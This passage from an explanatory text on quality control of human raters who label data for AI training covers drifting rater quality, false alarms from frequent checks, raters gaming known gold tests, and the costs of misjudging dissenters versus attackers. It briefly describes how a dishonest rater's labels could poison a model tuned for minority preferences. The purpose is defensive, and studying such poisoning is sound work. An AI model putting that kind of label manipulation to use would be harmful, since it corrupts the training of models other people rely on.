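So far we have treated each rater as one type, but people get tired, change employers or sell their accounts. Suppose a rater labels 1,900 pairs correctly and then falsifies 50 of the next 100. Their overall error rate is 2.5%, but their error rate over the last 100 labels is 50%. A developer should therefore compare a rater's recent work with their older work, and treat a gold test passed in January as weak evidence about the quality of their work in June.

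Frequent checks will flag many honest raters by chance. If a weekly test has a false alarm rate of 1%, about 41% of honest raters will fail it at least once in a year. Unless an alarm is very strong, it should lead to a closer look at the rater's work rather than a penalty.

Raters also adapt to tests they know about. Those trying to save effort do just enough to pass, and Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that using too few gold questions leaves a system open to attack by its raters. Passing a test is weaker evidence of honesty once raters know it exists, because people with something to hide have a reason to prepare. The developer can keep some tests secret, replace gold questions regularly and vary when they appear.

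A bad rater who has been removed may come back. According to Landymore, some of the spammers caught at Scale AI returned by using a VPN, which hides a user's real internet address. A new account has no record, so the developer has to rely on the prior. Giving newcomers less influence until they have completed some checked work limits the damage, although it slows down honest newcomers.

### What each mistake costs

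In the worked example, dismissing all 46 raters who fit the pattern would remove 10 dishonest raters and 36 honest ones. This makes sense only if keeping a dishonest rater does more than 3.6 times as much harm as removing an honest one. That may be true if the theme is dangerous drug combinations, but probably isn't if the theme is the tone of birthday messages.

A dissenter who is wrongly dismissed loses their income, and the developer loses a source of minority opinion. Wrongful dismissals do happen in commercial labelling. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes documents that Scale AI had left open to the public, including a list of workers it had "mistakenly banned".

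Mistaking an attacker for a dissenter can be worse than ignoring the disagreement. A developer who respects minority tastes might train a separate version of the model for people who seem to share them, and the attacker's labels would then influence that version much more than they would a model trained on the pooled data.

If the developer mistakes steering for sabotage, it may ban the rater but leave the bonus that made lying profitable, so the next rater will have the same reason to lie. Mistaking carelessness for sabotage loses raters who might have improved, and replacing them is expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, discarding over half the crowdworkers raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

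While the developer investigates a rater, it can hold back their labels on medicines, keep their other work and continue paying them. It can restore the labels if the rater turns out to be a dissenter, and if not, holding them back will have kept false labels from reaching the model.
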